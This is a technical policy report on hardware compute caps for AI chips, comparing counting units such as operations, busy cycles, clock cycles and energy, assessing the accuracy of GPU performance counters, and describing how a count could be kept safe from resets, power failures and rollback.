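- The length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. A chip that multiplies 4-bit numbers and adds up the products in 32 bits is doing 4-bit operations.
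- If a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, only the dense rate counts.
- If different formats give different results, the highest one counts.

Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need an export licence. A chip reaches that level with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, in both BF16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8), because halving the length of the inputs doubles the rate.

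The equivalence holds for FP4 on Nvidia's GB200 but not on the newer GB300. The GB300 is six times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, rather than four times, so its TPP is 50% higher in FP4, and the FP4 figure is the one that counts. Running at its peak in FP4, a GB300 would reach a cap on weighted operations in two-thirds of the time it would take in BF16, and a cap on raw operations in one-sixth of the time. Weighting by bits therefore still removes most of the difference between formats, but only because of how Nvidia has divided up its chips, and designers don't have to keep the rates in proportion.

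TPP is a rate and a cap needs a total, but TPP's weighting by bit length also works for totals. A weighted cap that allows a BF16 run of 10²⁵ operations would also allow an FP4 run of 4 × 10²⁵. Nvidia's results with NVFP4 suggest that this would be unfair, because a 4-bit operation contributes much more than a quarter of what a 16-bit one does to training. Weighting by bits measures how much of the chip an operation occupies. For tracking a model's progress, the Commission's unit, which counts every operation equally, is probably better, as long as developers keep finding ways to make short formats work.

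### Instructions and busy cycles

To count operations, a chip has to track how much arithmetic each instruction involves. Counting instructions is simpler, since the chip only needs to add one each time it sends an instruction to a matrix unit. But matrix instructions vary in size. The H100's main BF16 matrix instruction multiplies a block of 64 × 16 numbers by a second block that can have from 8 to 256 columns, so one instruction can perform from 16,384 to 524,288 operations. Programmers could do more arithmetic under a cap on instructions by choosing larger blocks, which efficient software does anyway. To correct for this, the chip would have to weight each instruction by its size, which amounts to counting operations.

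A better shortcut is to count busy cycles, the clock cycles in which a matrix unit is working. The signal can be just one bit per matrix unit per cycle. An H100 has 528 matrix units, each doing 1,024 BF16 operations or 2,048 FP8 operations in a busy cycle. An FP8 operation therefore uses half as much of the allowance as a BF16 one, the same ratio as in TPP. With structured sparsity, the count reflects only the MACs that the chip executes, because skipped ones take no time.

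So busy cycles come close to a count weighted by bits, and the chip doesn't have to identify the format. Where a chip's rates aren't in proportion to the length of its numbers, busy cycles treat the formats more evenly than TPP does. A GB300 running at full capacity would use up its allowance at the same speed in FP4 as in BF16, though it would perform many more operations in FP4. Like an operation count, busy cycles include padding and recomputation.

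### Clock cycles

The simplest candidate is the total number of clock ticks, whether or not the matrix units are working. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, chose it for a version of offline licensing that manufacturers could deliver as an update to the chip's built-in software. The paper gives four reasons:

- Clock cycles are the closest stand-in for the time a chip is in use, which is an easy quantity to write rules about.
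- The aim is to switch chips on or off, so the meter doesn't need to provide fine control over what they do.
- Every AI chip can keep track of its clock cycles.
- Chips probably have several clocks, and comparing them could reveal tampering.

Petrie's example licence allows one chip 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.83 billion ticks per second, an H100 would get through them in about 6.3 days. The dense BF16 peak is 540,672 operations per tick, so the licence permits at most

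10¹⁵ × 540,672 ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations

or twice that, 1.1 × 10²¹, in FP8. At 40% utilisation, the BF16 figure falls to 2.2 × 10²⁰. If the chip spent the whole time waiting for data, the cycles would run out just as quickly and the owner would have nothing to show for them.

A cap in cycles is simple, but it can't precisely limit the number of operations. To be sure that no H100 exceeded 10²¹ operations in BF16 or FP8, a regulator would have to assume constant FP8 use at the peak rate and allow only 9.2 × 10¹⁴ cycles. An owner who trained in BF16 at 40% utilisation would then get 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a fifth of the intended limit. A larger allowance would give that owner more operations but let others exceed the limit.

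A cycle counter does measure chip-time, though, which is the N × L part of the Commission's hardware formula. The 370,000 chip-hours in the Commission's example come to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ cycles, or around 2,400 of Petrie's licences. The peak rate H is public, but it depends on the number format. The developer or a second meter would still have to supply utilisation, the most uncertain term.

Clock cycles are much better suited to export controls than to enforcing a threshold on training compute. If the purpose is to make a smuggled chip useless, the exact number of operations it does before it stops matters little, and a cheap meter that every chip can support is more useful than an exact one.

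### Energy and memory traffic

According to Ansari, RAND's researchers listed several other quantities that the H100 already has counters for, including floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and power consumption. The list also includes traffic over NVLink, which connects Nvidia's chips to one another, and over PCIe, which connects a chip to its host computer.

Energy is an attractive unit for a cap because a chip can't do arithmetic without it. At its rated power of 700 watts and its dense BF16 peak, an H100 does about 1.4 trillion operations per joule, so 10²¹ operations would take about 200 kilowatt-hours. In FP8, the same number of operations would take about half as much. Real workloads would need more, since a chip also uses power while it waits and while it moves data. The energy per operation also varies with temperature, voltage and the numbers being multiplied.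 An energy cap would therefore allow two owners of identical chips different amounts of computation if one cooled their chip better than the other.

Energy use measured outside the chip is already a crude sign of AI training. Ansari cites BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Power readings alone can't distinguish such a run from a climate simulation or financial modelling, and nobody has published a rate of false alarms. A cap meant to restrict only AI training would therefore need a second signal, while a cap on all of a chip's work would not.

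Memory traffic is a worse guide to training, as the 4096 × 4096 matrix product shows. In BF16, the chip has to read two matrices and write one, moving about 101 million bytes if it fetches nothing twice. The product takes 1.37 × 10¹¹ operations, or about 1,365 per byte. But a chip generating text for a single user typically multiplies a weight matrix by one column of numbers at a time. It still has to read all 16.8 million weights but performs only 33.6 million operations, or about one per byte.

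A cap on memory traffic could therefore stop a chip answering one user after it has done less than a thousandth of the arithmetic that the same cap would allow in training. Serving many users at once reduces the difference, because the chip can use each weight several times after reading it. Some chips, such as Groq's processors, would have hardly any off-chip traffic to count, because they keep the model's weights in memory on the chip itself.

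Regulators care about memory because it limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a policy under which exports of advanced chips to China can get case-by-case review only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H100, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second, is under both limits. The policy restricts how fast a chip can work and doesn't require anyone to meter what it does after the sale, but it shows that regulators are willing to combine units when one isn't enough.

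For AI systems already in use, a cap could be written in units of output. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose that the people affected by an AI agent should jointly decide how much computation it gets. They require a budget that hardware can meter, and suggest operations, tokens, running time or tool calls as the unit. Tokens would be easy for the public to understand, but the amount of arithmetic behind each one depends on the model. A model that uses 55 billion weights per token does about 55 times as much arithmetic per token as one that uses a billion. Tokens and tool calls are also features of the software, so a circuit that counts only arithmetic couldn't count them.

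### How units age

The number of operations a chip can do per clock cycle has risen quickly. In 16-bit formats, Nvidia's V100 (2017) could do 81,920 per cycle, the A100 (2020) 221,184 and the H100 (2022) 540,672. A cap of 10¹⁵ cycles would therefore have allowed 6.6 times as much arithmetic on an H100 as on a V100. A cap written in joules would have loosened more slowly, because operations per joule rose about 3.4-fold over the same period, based on the chips' rated figures.

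Ageing of this kind is harmless if each chip model gets its own limit, because the hardware doesn't change after the sale, but it becomes a problem when a rule sets one number for every chip. US export controls had this problem in the 1990s, when they measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, using a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance. The control level was 260 until 1998, when it rose to 2,000. One part of the regulations kept a separate level of 500, which officials repeatedly forgot to update.

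By 2006 the formula itself was obsolete, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why. The old formula included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do in bulk for sound and video, so it overstated those processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also failed to separate ordinary machines from the specialised supercomputers that worried the government. Officials considered counting processors instead, or adding the bandwidth of memory and connections to the formula, but found that every alternative was hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

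The replacement counted only 64-bit floating-point operations. It multiplied the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to long rows of numbers, and by 0.3 for everything else. This was sensible for weapons simulations but would have been useless for AI, since Google's first TPU, which computed with 8-bit integers, would have scored zero. The government began counting operations on shorter numbers again in October 2022, when it wanted to restrict AI chips.

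Here is how the candidates for a cap compare:

| Unit | Cost of measuring it | Treatment of formats | Link to useful training work | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw operations | Moderate: the chip must know the size of each instruction | Equal per operation | Closest, but includes padding and recomputation | Good, unless even shorter formats train less well |
| Operations × bits | Moderate: the chip must also know the format | Nearly equal per second | Undercounts training in short formats | Depends on how designers divide up the chip |
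| Matrix instructions | Low | Arbitrary | Poor, because sizes vary | Poor: sizes change between generations |
| Busy cycles | Low | Equal per second of matrix work | Good within one format | Needs a new conversion for each chip |
| Clock cycles | Lowest | Equal per second | Poor: includes waiting | Needs a new conversion for each chip |
| Energy | Low, but imprecise | Short formats use less | Poor: varies with conditions | Drifts as chips become more efficient |
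| Memory traffic | Low | Short formats use less | Poor: penalises inference | Fails for chips that keep their data on board |

For a limit on training, the best option is probably to keep a separate tally of operations for each number format and decide the weighting later. Adding up the floating-point tallies would give a figure in the EU's unit. Multiplying each tally by its format's length in bits and adding the results would give one in the export-control unit. If the weights came with the licence, regulators could also revise them when developers learned to train with shorter numbers. A lifetime cap wouldn't allow this, because the manufacturer would have to fix the weights at the factory along with the limit.

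The cheaper meters would still be a useful check. An H100 can do at most 540,672 dense BF16 operations per clock tick, so a higher count would have to be wrong, and a busy chip that recorded almost no arithmetic would be suspicious. Petrie recommends comparing several readings in this way and suggests that a chip with inconsistent readings should lose the rest of its current licence.

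## How do today's chips count operations, and how accurate are the counts?

Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators can already count matrix operations separately for each number format, and Nvidia's counts are almost exact on simple tests. But these are performance counters, designed for tuning programs, not for running for years or resisting tampering by an owner who wants a lower count.

A count can be wrong for four reasons:

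- Software converts instructions into operations incorrectly.
- The manufacturer has defined the event too loosely.
- The counter covers only part of the chip, or runs only part of the time.
- The person running the chip can switch the counter off or reset it.

### From instructions to operations

A performance counter is a register connected to a signal on the chip. In the simplest case, it adds one at every clock tick when the signal is on. For arithmetic, the signal often marks an instruction, so the chip or its software multiplies the number of instructions by the number of operations in each to get the operation count.

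The multiplier, or number of operations per matrix instruction, differs between chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes for Nvidia's older generations. One matrix instruction on the V100 multiplies two 16 × 16 blocks, which takes 16³ = 4,096 multiply-accumulates (MACs), or 8,192 operations. The A100's instruction performs half as many. On the H100, one instruction can perform up to 524,288 operations, so applying the V100's multiplier could undercount them by a factor of 64.

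Nvidia's profiling tool, Nsight Compute, reports operations directly, and replies on the company's developer forum recommend this over converting instruction counts (for example, in *How many FLOPs does one tensor_op_hmma instruction do?*). For the RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020, the tool lists 20 counters for the matrix units. They cover floating-point formats from 16 to 64 bits and integers of 1, 4 and 8 bits. FP16 has two sets of counters, depending on whether the chip keeps the running total in 16 or 32 bits. Most formats have one counter for dense arithmetic, one for structured sparsity and one that doesn't distinguish between them.

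Whether an owner can read these counters depends on the software as well as the chip. In the forum thread *Tensor Core Flops*, an RTX 3090 user couldn't find them in version 2025.2.1 of the tool, but version 2025.3.0 listed them for the same hardware.

AMD's matrix counters record operations in units of 512, according to *MI300 and MI200 Series performance counters and metrics*. The 4096 × 4096 × 4096 product in BF16 takes 1.37 × 10¹¹ operations, so without padding the counter would rise by about 268 million. Several formats have separate counters, but AMD describes its validation of the whole set as preliminary and still in progress. AMD's measure of FP8 matrix operations works only on the MI300 series and later chips, according to *System Speed-of-Light*; earlier chips have no FP8 matrix arithmetic.

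Pedersen and colleagues, all at Nvidia, checked the company's operation counters against matrix products of known size. They calculated how many operations each product should take, including the zeros that software adds to fill incomplete tiles. For Nvidia's main family of matrix routines, the prediction was within 1,000 operations of the count in every test. On the 4096 × 4096 × 4096 product, an error of 1,000 would be less than one part in 100 million.

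So a chip can very accurately count the operations it executes. But the test covered one multiplication at a time and used a profiler that slows programs down, so it doesn't show that the same counters could count accurately throughout a training job lasting months.

### Instructions that do no work

AMD's chips apply an ordinary arithmetic instruction to 64 pieces of data at once, each in its own "lane", and a program can switch off lanes it doesn't need. According to AMD's *Pipeline metrics*, the counters include every instruction the chip issues, even if all the lanes are off. A floating-point multiply-add therefore adds 128 operations to the total, two per lane, however many lanes are on.

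An older version of AMD's *Pipeline metrics* describes other counting conventions. An instruction that adds two pairs of numbers in each lane counts as one addition per lane, half the true number. An integer multiply-add counts as one operation and a floating-point multiply-add as two, whereas US export rules treat both the same way.

These conventions matter little because AI models do most of their arithmetic in the matrix units. Pedersen and colleagues cite an estimate that matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the operations in a layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Even if a chip counted each of the other operations ten times, the total would be less than 2% too high. A loose definition of a matrix operation would cause a much larger error.

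### Partial coverage

A chip can have more events to count than registers to count them with. Nvidia's *Profiling*, the manual for part of the company's data-centre monitoring software, describes how the software handles this. On the T4, an older inference chip, it can measure the activity of the matrix units and the 32-bit arithmetic units at the same time. If the user also requests FP16 or FP64 activity, the software alternates between measurements and estimates the full figures from samples. If the user requests readings too often, some come back as zero.

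Some counters have also covered only part of the chip. In 2014, Nvidia's *Performance Counters* described a method that could observe only some of the chip's identical units at once. It scaled up the result on the assumption that all the units were equally busy. If it observed a quarter of them, for example, it would multiply their count by four. To cover every unit, a developer could run the same code several times and observe different units on each run, but the work could be distributed slightly differently each time.

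Sampling works well for diagnosing a slow program, because a developer needs only a typical figure. It is much less suitable for a cap, which has to count all of the work, and nobody is going to repeat a training run just to count its operations. A meter for a cap would need to cover every matrix unit continuously.

### Who controls the counters?

For years, Nvidia's Linux drivers have required administrator rights to use the profiling counters. This keeps out ordinary users, but a chip's owner is normally also its administrator. An administrator can also pause data collection, and the readings stay blank until someone resumes it.

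Pausing the monitoring software can be innocent. Engineers have to do it before they can examine a program in detail, because Nvidia's developer tools need some of the same counters. If a cap relied on the monitoring software, the total would leave out any work done during the pause.

Nvidia also disables the counters in its confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data and code from the company that operates the server. In a white paper on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, Nvidia says someone could use the readings to infer what the chip is doing. Detailed operation counts might, for instance, reveal the size of each layer in a secret model. Developers who need the counters can use a separate mode called CC-DevTools, which keeps the encryption but makes the readings available.

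This complicates a cap, because confidential computing has features that a regulator would want, such as a way for the chip to prove it is running genuine firmware. But the conflict comes mostly from detailed readings. A cap could keep its count inside the chip and reveal only that the chip had reached the limit. Even a monthly total would disclose little about a model's individual layers. The manufacturer would have to provide a counter that keeps running in confidential mode but hides its detailed readings.

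### Estimating operations from busy cycles

Pedersen and colleagues wanted a measure of efficiency that would work for every job in a data centre. In an internal review at Nvidia, only about 20% of workloads reported their utilisation, because each training program needed extra code to calculate it.

They used two readings that Nvidia's monitoring software already provides for any job. One is the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are busy, and the other is the clock speed:

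utilisation ≈ share of busy cycles × (current clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Suppose an H100's matrix units are busy for 40% of cycles and the clock is running at 1.4 GHz. The maximum clock for the matrix units is 1.83 GHz, so their estimated throughput is 0.40 × 1.4 / 1.83 ≈ 31% of peak. The dense BF16 peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so the chip is doing about 303 trillion per second. Multiplying the rate for each sampling interval by the interval's length and adding up the results would give a running total of operations.

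Clock speed affects how many operations a chip performs per second. In an example in Nvidia's manual, an A100's matrix units were busy for about 93% of cycles, but the chip performed only 253 trillion operations per second, or 81% of its 312 trillion peak. A reduced clock speed probably explains most of the difference between the two percentages.

Pedersen and colleagues examined several possible errors in the estimate:

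- **Padding.** For matrices with at least 4,096 rows and dimensions in multiples of 128, padding added 2–3% to the operations on average and 9% at most. For other large matrices, the average was around 5%. Small matrices, which are rare in large training runs, could need more than 50% extra.
- **Clock readings.** The software takes a momentary reading of the clock speed, which changes constantly. During one long multiplication on an H100, it ranged from about 1.2 to 1.56 GHz. These fluctuations mostly averaged out. In a test lasting 50 minutes, with readings 30 seconds apart, they added an uncertainty of less than 0.22 percentage points.
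- **The wrong maximum.** Other parts of the H100 can run at 1.98 GHz. Using that figure instead of 1.83 GHz would make every estimate about 8% too low, and averaging wouldn't help.
- **Software choices.** Nvidia's matrix library sometimes uses circuits for a different format from the one the programmer requested.

Researchers timed 500 matrix products of random sizes for each of seven combinations of chip and number format, running each for five minutes. For FP16 on the H100, the utilisation estimate was off by an average of 1.9 percentage points, which fell to 0.06 after they removed the effect of padding. On the newer GB200, estimates remained about one point too low after the same correction. At 40% utilisation, an error of one point is 2.5% of the operations, far less than the 30% margin that the European Commission allows for estimates of training compute.

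### What happened on 608 real jobs

The production test covered 608 training jobs that an Nvidia research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 chips each. Pedersen and colleagues took readings every 30 seconds and compared each job's average with the utilisation that the training software reported.

The correlation between the two measures was 0.53, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly in step. It rose to 0.78 after the researchers excluded 82 jobs in which the training software had miscalculated the operations. The paper's abstract gives only the higher figure. The exclusion is reasonable, since the researchers found specific mistakes in the software's formulas. But they looked for mistakes in the jobs where the two measures disagreed most, so 0.78 somewhat overstates the agreement.

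One of the mistakes affected a model with 16 billion weights, trained on 288 chips. The model sends each token through a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, after shrinking the data from 2,048 numbers to 512. The software's formula didn't account for this shrinking, so it overcounted operations about threefold. The software reported a utilisation of 54%, against 26% from the hardware. Correcting the formula lowered the software's figure to 18%, which left the hardware estimate about 40% higher. The paper doesn't explain this gap, but padding and recomputation could account for much of it.

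Recomputation certainly caused the discrepancy in a later case, which involved an image and video generation model on 256 GB200s. The software figure was 26% and the hardware figure was 34%. Including the repeated forward pass in the software's formula raised its figure to 33%. Both original figures were sensible, since only the hardware figure was meant to include repeated work.

Agreement was better on large jobs. In every group of jobs with at least 768 chips, the average difference was below five percentage points. For the 48 jobs on 16 chips, the average difference was 12 points, about half of their reported utilisation. Of the 526 jobs that remained after the exclusions, about 88 differed by more than 10 points. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large differences consistently came from errors in the software, but they show this only for the cases they investigated and not for those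 88.

A correlation of 0.78 shows that the hardware estimate is useful for distinguishing efficient jobs from inefficient ones. It is much weaker evidence that a cumulative total would be accurate, because constant errors don't lower a correlation. A counter that always recorded half of the operations would correlate perfectly with the true count, but under a cap it would let its owner run twice as many operations as intended.

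The accuracy of a total depends on whether the errors in individual jobs cancel out. If a chip ran 100 equally long jobs and each estimate was off by six points in a random direction, the overall average would be off by only about 0.6 points. But if padding added 3% to every job, it would also add 3% to the total. Across the 608 jobs, average utilisation was 25.1% by the software's figures and 25.0% by the hardware's. Some of this agreement is luck, which makes it weaker evidence that totals are accurate. The software's figures were far too high in many of the excluded jobs, so the hardware's must have been higher on average in the rest.

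A long training run on 6,144 GB200s provides better evidence. Pedersen and colleagues collected 711 hours of data from it, divided into 174 jobs. The correlation between the two measures was 0.718 for individual moments and 0.977 for job averages, so averaging canceled out most of the short-term noise. The measures also agreed to within one percentage point on average.

The run also showed how busy cycles depend on the number format. Engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of FP4, FP8 and BF16 to BF16 alone. During those periods, the chips did roughly the same number of operations per second, but the matrix units were busy for more of the time, so a total based on busy cycles would have risen faster.

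The people who ran these jobs also had no reason to falsify the readings. The study therefore shows only how accurate the estimate is when the operator cooperates, which is an easier case than when the operator tampers with the readings.

### What processor counters got wrong

Researchers have studied counters on ordinary processors for much longer. *Can Hardware Performance Counters be Trusted?* (Weaver and McKee, 2008) tested whether several generations of processors counted completed instructions consistently. Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2013) ran a larger study, *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations*. They hand-wrote a program that executes about 227 million instructions, so they knew exactly what each counter should show, and ran it ten times on each of several Intel and AMD processors.

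Few counters gave the expected number every time. Most counted an extra instruction whenever the processor interrupted the program, for example to respond to a timer. Others counted certain instructions twice or missed them. The manufacturers did not guarantee accuracy.

For a cap, the size of these errors matters more than how often they occur. When Weaver and colleagues ran a set of standard test programs on one Intel processor, the totals for completed instructions were all within 0.7% of the expected values. But on the handwritten program, the main floating-point counter recorded 26.6 million events on one AMD chip and 115 million on another, because AMD had defined the event differently on the two chips. Some counters included only arithmetic, while others included any instruction that involved floating-point numbers.

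The floating-point counters in Intel's Sandy Bridge processors, introduced in 2011, had another fault. They added one each time the processor issued an instruction. If the data hadn't arrived from memory, the processor rejected the instruction and reissued it later, sometimes many times, and most of these attempts could be counted. John McCalpin described the problem in *Notes on the mystery of hardware cache performance counters* (University of Texas at Austin, 2013). For matrix multiplication, which reuses data heavily, the overcount could be as low as a few percent. For STREAM, a test that mostly moves data to and from memory, the count could be four to six times too high.

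The developers of PAPI, a widely used library for reading counters, also got counts that were too high, by 1–2% for optimised matrix multiplication and by a factor of 2.8 to 6.5 for STREAM. McCalpin doubted that anyone could correct the figures afterwards, because the number of repeated attempts depended on memory delays, clock speed and details that Intel hadn't published. Intel disabled the floating-point counters in its later Haswell processors. It brought back improved counters in subsequent generations, which count instructions only when they finish.

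An AI accelerator with the Sandy Bridge fault would count training operations almost correctly, since training consists mostly of large matrix products. Generating text for a single user involves much more waiting for memory, so the accelerator could count several times as many operations as it performed and use up its compute allowance that much faster.

### Checking the count against electricity use

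An outside measurement, most obviously of electricity use, could catch a badly wrong counter because it can be made without trusting the chip. Little published work estimates operations from electricity use. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, using Nvidia's counters to help model energy use. Its data came from four weeks of readings on working machines, taken once a minute.

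Electricity use gives only a rough estimate of how many operations a chip has performed. The H100 is rated at about 1.4 trillion BF16 operations per joule, but that assumes full clock speed. In the long multiplication that Pedersen and colleagues monitored, power and temperature limits held the clock to an average of 1.35 GHz. If the chip was drawing its full 700 watts, it could do at most about 1.04 trillion operations per joule at that speed. A reading of 100 kilowatt-hours could therefore mean anywhere from 3.8 × 10²⁰ to 5.1 × 10²⁰ BF16 operations, even if the chip's matrix units were never idle.

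Idle time makes the estimate much less accurate. A chip that used 100 kilowatt-hours and recorded only 10¹⁹ operations might have a faulty counter, but it might also have spent most of the time waiting for data or running a simulation outside the matrix units. An electricity reading could therefore show little more than that a chip was worth inspecting. Someone would also have to collect the readings, which removes part of the appeal of a cap that enforces itself.

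The developer's records allow a more precise check. For a standard language model, an auditor could compare the chips' total with 6 × weights × tokens. The chips' total could be up to a third higher because of recomputation, and a few percent higher still because of padding. Comparisons like this exposed the mistakes in Nvidia's training software, and they could also expose a faulty counter. But the auditor would need to trust or verify the developer's figures for weights and tokens.

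### Would a purpose-built counter be better?

Conversion errors should be the easiest to eliminate. A matrix unit needs the size and format of the blocks it multiplies, so a circuit beside it could add the correct number of operations to the tally for that format. Nvidia's existing counters come close to this. Each new number format would need a tally from the day the chip went on sale. Counting busy cycles as well would be a sensible precaution, because that count would include arithmetic in formats without a tally.

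A purpose-built counter could also use a much stricter definition of an operation, adding to the total only when a matrix unit finishes a calculation, as Intel eventually did for floating-point instructions. The manufacturer would have to publish rules for counting sparse arithmetic and test the counter against matrix products of known size. The total would still include padding and recomputation, so regulators would have to allow for them when setting the limit.

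Full coverage mostly requires more registers. Each of the H100's 528 matrix units would need its own counter, running continuously. The registers would also have to be long enough not to overflow. At the dense BF16 peak, a 64-bit register that counted every operation on the chip would overflow after about five hours, and an 80-bit one after 39 years. Giving every matrix unit its own 80-bit register would take only about 5 kilobytes of storage for each format. Counting in larger units, as AMD does, would reduce the storage further.

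User control over the counters is the one problem that better counting can't solve. A meter used to enforce a compute cap would have to keep running while engineers debug their programs and while the chip is in confidential mode, and the administrator would have to be unable to pause it. Today's monitoring software lets the administrator pause the counters, for good practical reasons, so the meter would have to be separate from the counters that developers use.

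## How could a count be kept for years without being lost or reset?

A counter needs enough digits to last, because an ordinary register that fills up starts again from zero, which would erase the record. For a count of single operations, 64 bits are far too few, and the 80 bits that would last 39 years on an H100 would last less than five months on a chip a hundred times as fast. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets aside 96 bits for each chip's tally:

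2⁹⁶ operations ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) ≈ 8.0 × 10¹³ seconds ≈ 2.5 million years

That is far more than necessary, since O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of an AI accelerator at around three years.

Counting in larger units also works. If one unit is a trillion operations, a 40-bit total lasts 35 years on an H100. A small register counts operations until they add up to a full unit, so a power cut would leave only about a millisecond of work uncounted. Either way, the total should stop at its highest value instead of returning to zero.

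So width is a cheap problem to solve. Keeping the total when the power goes off is harder.

### Why flash memory can't record every operation

A chip would count in SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, which loses its data when the power is off. Flash memory keeps its data without power, but it is slow to write and wears out.

These limits were severe for the monotonic counters that some Intel processors provided with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature that isolates sensitive programs from the rest of a computer. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) found that each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that about 1.05 million writes made the memory unusable. A program that updated its counter every 250 milliseconds would wear out the memory in about three days. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*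 (2017) measured 60 milliseconds per increment on Windows.

An H100 can do at least 7.9 × 10¹³ operations in the time one of Matetic's increments took, so the chip has to count in SRAM and save the total only occasionally.

How often a chip can save its count depends on the memory that stores it. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) compares SGX counters with counters in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers, and in a protected area of eMMC, a common type of flash storage. At the low end, Microchip's *Monotonic Counter* describes a security chip whose counter stops at 10,000. The table shows how long each counter would last at one save an hour or one a minute.

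| Counter | Write limit | Time per write | Life with hourly saves | Life with saves every minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 1.05 million | 80–250 ms | 120 years | 2 years |
| TPM | 300,000 to 1.4 million | about 25 ms | 34 to 160 years | 7 months to 2.7 years |
| eMMC protected area | 4.3 billion | about 20 ms | 490,000 years | 8,200 years |
| Microchip SHA105 | 10,000 | — | 14 months | 7 days |

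The eMMC limit is 2³² − 1, the highest number that fits in 32 bits, so it probably reflects the counter's width rather than the lifespan of the flash cells. Manufacturers may also allow far fewer writes than the memory can physically withstand. Intel's *Monotonic Counters*, which covers small programs running on a separate security processor, gives a limit of 100 increments per program per day or per restart. That is enough to save a count every hour, but not every minute.

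### What happens when the power fails

O'Gara and colleagues suggest hourly saving as a compromise. In an hour at its dense peak, an H100 does

9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

and this is the most that one power failure could erase. Under a cap of 10²¹ operations, it is 0.36% of the allowance, which hardly matters if failures are rare accidents. But the owner controls the power supply and benefits from every lost hour. The total therefore has to stay correct however often the power fails, and whatever the timing.

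O'Gara and colleagues propose adding a capacitor, a component that stores a little electrical energy. When the power supply drops, the capacitor keeps the counter running long enough to copy the total from SRAM to flash. It only has to power the counter and its memory, not the whole 700-watt chip. If those parts drew one watt and the write took 250 milliseconds, a quarter of a joule would be enough.

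Another option is to round the total up each time the chip starts. If the chip saved its total every hour, it could add a full hour of peak work at every start, so the recorded total would never be too low. This would use up some of the owner's allowance, and large clusters stop often. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, according to *Technical Options*. If every interruption had restarted every chip, rounding up would have added 1.7 × 10²¹ operations to each chip's total. A chip running at 40% utilisation would have done only 1.8 × 10²¹ operations in that time, so rounding up would have nearly doubled the count. This is a worst case, because most interruptions don't require switching off the whole cluster. Saving every minute would reduce the overcount to 1.5%, but would cause much more wear.

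A sensible design would probably use both methods. The capacitor would save the exact total at an ordinary shutdown, and the chip would round up only if it found no record of a completed save.

The count could also be stored in fuses instead of flash. A fuse is a tiny link that the chip can burn through but never repair, so nobody can lower the count. Ordinary binary counting doesn't work with fuses because it has to turn ones back into zeros, as when going from 3 to 4 changes 011 to 100. The chip has to burn one fuse per step instead, so 100 fuses count only to 100. With 1,000 fuses and a lifetime cap of 10²² operations, each fuse would stand for 10¹⁹ operations, or about 2.8 hours at peak. If the chip burned each fuse at the start of a step, the owner could lose part of a step in a power failure, but no work could go uncounted.

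O'Gara and colleagues think fuses are practical only for rare events, such as activating a licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed using them this way and guessed that existing chips might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. The chip would record each licence as used on activation, and any unspent allowance would be lost when the power went off. An H100 uses up one of Petrie's example licences in about 6.3 days, so 100 fuses would cover 21 months of continuous running. For 100 fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days, and the owner could lose nearly all of that in one power cut.

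Software engineers have also used the technique of recording in advance. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a database that advances its hardware counter when it starts, before accepting requests, instead of after each change. This greatly reduces wear, but the design relies on well-maintained machines that rarely stop without warning.

### Old copies, missing copies and wrong copies

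A chip that saves its total in flash may not read back the latest one. Intel kept the SGX counters in flash outside the processor, in a memory chip that also held the computer's start-up software. If a compute cap stored its total this way, somebody could replace that total with an earlier one, which security researchers call a rollback. A digital signature wouldn't reveal the change, because the earlier total was also genuine when the chip signed it. Chockler and Gotsman note that the protected environments inside processors guard a program only while it is running, and that its stored data becomes vulnerable once the power is off.

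The usual defence is to give each saved copy a version number and keep the latest number in a monotonic counter. At start-up, the chip compares the two numbers and does not run if the copy is out of date. The counter has to advance only once per save, but each save uses one of its limited number of writes.

Hartono and colleagues reduced the number of writes by grouping several saves under one version number. Their system confirms each save immediately and advances the counter later, so the newest data is briefly unprotected. A crash can also leave the data and the counter mismatched, and the program then won't start. On an accelerator, the same mismatch could disable a chip whose owner had done nothing wrong. The chip would need a way to finish an interrupted save without accepting an older total.

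Routine maintenance can also erase counts. Matetic and colleagues found that reinstalling Intel's supporting software deleted all of the SGX counters on a machine, and that the software then had to contact an Intel server before it would provide counters again. If a chip with a compute cap lost its total, it would have to treat its allowance as used up, rather than restart from zero, until someone with authority restored the total.

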